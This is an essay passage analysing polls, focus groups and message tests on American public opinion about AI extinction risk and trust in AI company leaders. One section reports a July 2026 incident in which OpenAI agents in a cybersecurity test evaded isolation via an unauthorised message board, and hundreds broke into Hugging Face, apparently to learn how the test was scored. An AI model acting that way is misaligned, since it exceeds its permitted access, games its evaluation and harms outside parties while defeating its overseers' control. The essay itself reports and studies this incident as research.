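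Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for slower progress. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% said the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

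This is the best evidence so far on whether the public thinks the leaders are bluffing, though the question was about their fear, not their goal. Most people who believe a leader is afraid of what his company is building presumably also believe he means to build something very powerful. But the 26% could include people who think the companies want AGI and aren't afraid of it.

In the same poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore (2026) concluded in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Some people may have become worried because they believed the leaders, while others may already have been worried and found the leaders believable for that reason. If only about half said the leaders were sincere, at least 13% saw a moderate or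 greater risk without saying the leaders were sincere, so they had some other reason for concern.

Quinnipiac's September poll gives stronger evidence that people can distrust the companies and still worry about AI. It found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% gave both answers. The published totals don't show whether distrustful people worried more than others.

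*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), an analysis of the Sentience Institute's survey data, found that the less people trusted companies to develop AI safely, the more likely they were to support regulating it or slowing it down. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that distrustful people think disaster is more likely, since someone who thinks a company is greedy may want rules to protect jobs or privacy.

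These polls fit the rows of the table in which distrust raises the risk better than the row in which the companies are only bluffing. They also fit the reasons people gave Rethink Priorities in 2023 for rejecting the extinction warning, since bluffing by the companies was not among the main reasons. But a series of focus groups found some people who respond differently, which a national average can hide.

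### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, played scripts about the risks of AI to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they heard. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

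The July script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that future risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

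The break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", happened in July 2026 during a test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These 700 seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

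It makes sense that the break-in would persuade people who distrust the companies, because they don't have to decide whether Altman is sincere. The evidence is something that AI did, and an outside organisation investigated it. The break-in also seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, since California later sued OpenAI over it (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

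In the invented example, suppose the break-in was three times as likely to happen if AGI would escape control as if it wouldn't. The listener's probability of escape then rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Someone who still thinks the companies are bluffing, and keeps 0.3 for the middle step, raises their overall estimate from 1.8% to 4.5%. That is close to the 5.4% of the listener who believed the companies from the start.

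However, the break-in supports only part of the argument. It shows that AI agents can get out of a test environment and do things their makers didn't want, but not that the agents wanted power or that humans couldn't regain control of them. A short script about AI "escaping" could easily lead listeners to believe more than METR found.

### What the focus groups can't show

Engagious changed more than the reason for worrying between the two rounds. It also used the August script to admit that the risks sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which may have disarmed people who were about to make that objection. Participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't think was true of themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. People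 who are less annoyed by one part of a script may find the other parts more believable.

Removing the three leaders could have helped on its own, because some conservatives may have disliked one of them and stopped listening to the July script for that reason. If so, a script with neither the leaders nor the break-in would have done better than the July one, but Engagious doesn't report testing such a script.

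Focus groups are also small, and Engagious published no participant numbers or dial scores, so we can't tell how large the "sizable" effect was or whether it could be due to chance. Engagious didn't name a sponsor either, but the summary calls the optimistic script the "opposition" and lists the regulations "we need", so whoever paid for the research probably wanted AI regulation. Such a client would have good reason to want honest results, because a message that fails is useless to it, but less reason to publish disappointing ones.

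In July, people supported all six of the proposed policies, including safety tests by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. People may therefore support such rules without being convinced that loss of control is plausible. When Engagious played the optimistic script, participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, though they seem to have accepted that AI could become dangerous.

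### Believing a danger and acting on it

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a larger message test from the year before, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The results could be read as a reason for campaigners to avoid the subject of extinction altogether.

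Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children were also near the top, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

This method gives clear rankings, but the scores are only relative. Even if all 18 messages had alarmed everyone, one theme would still have ranked last. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could easily find a message about their child more compelling. So the test doesn't show that people found extinction implausible, and it doesn't contradict Engagious, which was trying to make future risks believable.

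The abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. One message, about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. With only three messages per theme, a badly written one can have that effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. None of these explanations concerns the companies' motives. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people said AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% said they did. The message test didn't measure whether those 42% responded differently.

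The third explanation fits the Engagious result well. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while nobody had experienced an AI takeover. The Hugging Face break-in, nine months after the message test, gave campaigners on AI risk a real event to describe, though it was not comparable to Hiroshima. A message about existential risk that mentioned the break-in might do better now.

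### An hour with a campaigner

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a warning about advanced AI to about 180 people at a Harvard event. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and does not run an AI company. He spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better.

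*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) didn't change their estimate, while 33% raised it and 7% lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

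| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as one would expect if the arguments themselves persuaded people. The experts' fall comes from two people, which is too few to interpret. Attendees rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, so people the talk impressed might have decided they had known very little before. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they are.

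People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares and Kestin also ran the survey themselves. Some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left because they were unconvinced.

Everyone heard the same speaker, which is the bigger problem for studying distrust. Soares wasn't selling an AI model, but he was promoting a book and defending a cause. The audience might have changed its mind just as much after an hour with Amodei. The survey also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out doubts about regulation but not about what the companies are trying to build. The results therefore can't show whether Soares changed people's opinions of the companies, the technology or the chance of controlling it.

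### The same warning from different people

To measure how the speaker affects people's judgement, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the speaker's name. The closest studies each depart slightly from this design.

The four passages that Field gave to AI experts had different arguments as well as different authors. In a pilot, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about catastrophic risk. One relied on the authority of experts and on the open letter that Musk signed. The other three were an explanation of how AI pursues goals, an analogy about superintelligence and a story about gradually losing control. The story raised concern most and the explanation of goals least, with the experts' text in between, but with only 25 people per text, the differences could easily be due to chance.

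In all, 79% of Wilson's participants said they had become more concerned. This figure is probably too high, because Wilson asked them directly how the text had changed their concern, which invites people to report a change, and had no control group that read something irrelevant. Twenty of the 100 participants were friends and family. In Wilson's own experience of such conversations, telling people "experts are concerned so you should be too" worked on some and not on others.

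In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters real quotations about AI from five public figures without naming the speakers. Pope Leo's call for the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment won the most agreement, at 60%, while 38% agreed with Altman's prediction of enormous gains from scientific progress. This shows which messages people like when they don't know who is speaking. Adding the names for a random half of the sample would have shown how much people's opinion of Altman changes their response to him, though none of the published quotations was a warning about loss of control.

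One online experiment did vary the speaker, but its subject was AI's effect on the environment. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Neither would make money from AI, so the result doesn't show what happens when a speaker has a commercial interest.

The right experiment would be cheap and could use an existing warning, the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, both signed in 2023. A pollster could honestly attribute it to Altman for one random group and to Bengio for another, and show it to a third without a name. Half of each group could also read a short account of the Hugging Face break-in. Everyone would then estimate the chances that AGI is feasible, that someone builds it and that it escapes control. Comparing the groups' answers would show which of these estimates the speaker affects.

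A study comparing two groups needs about 390 people in each to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them when answers are near 50%. Comparing the three versions of the warning would therefore take roughly 1,200 people, or about 2,300 to compare them separately with and without the break-in.

A warning from Bengio might do better. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, Americans said they trusted university researchers for guidance on AI safety, along with international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists. But one in five trusted nobody. A different messenger would probably do little to persuade them, and describing something that has already happened might do more.
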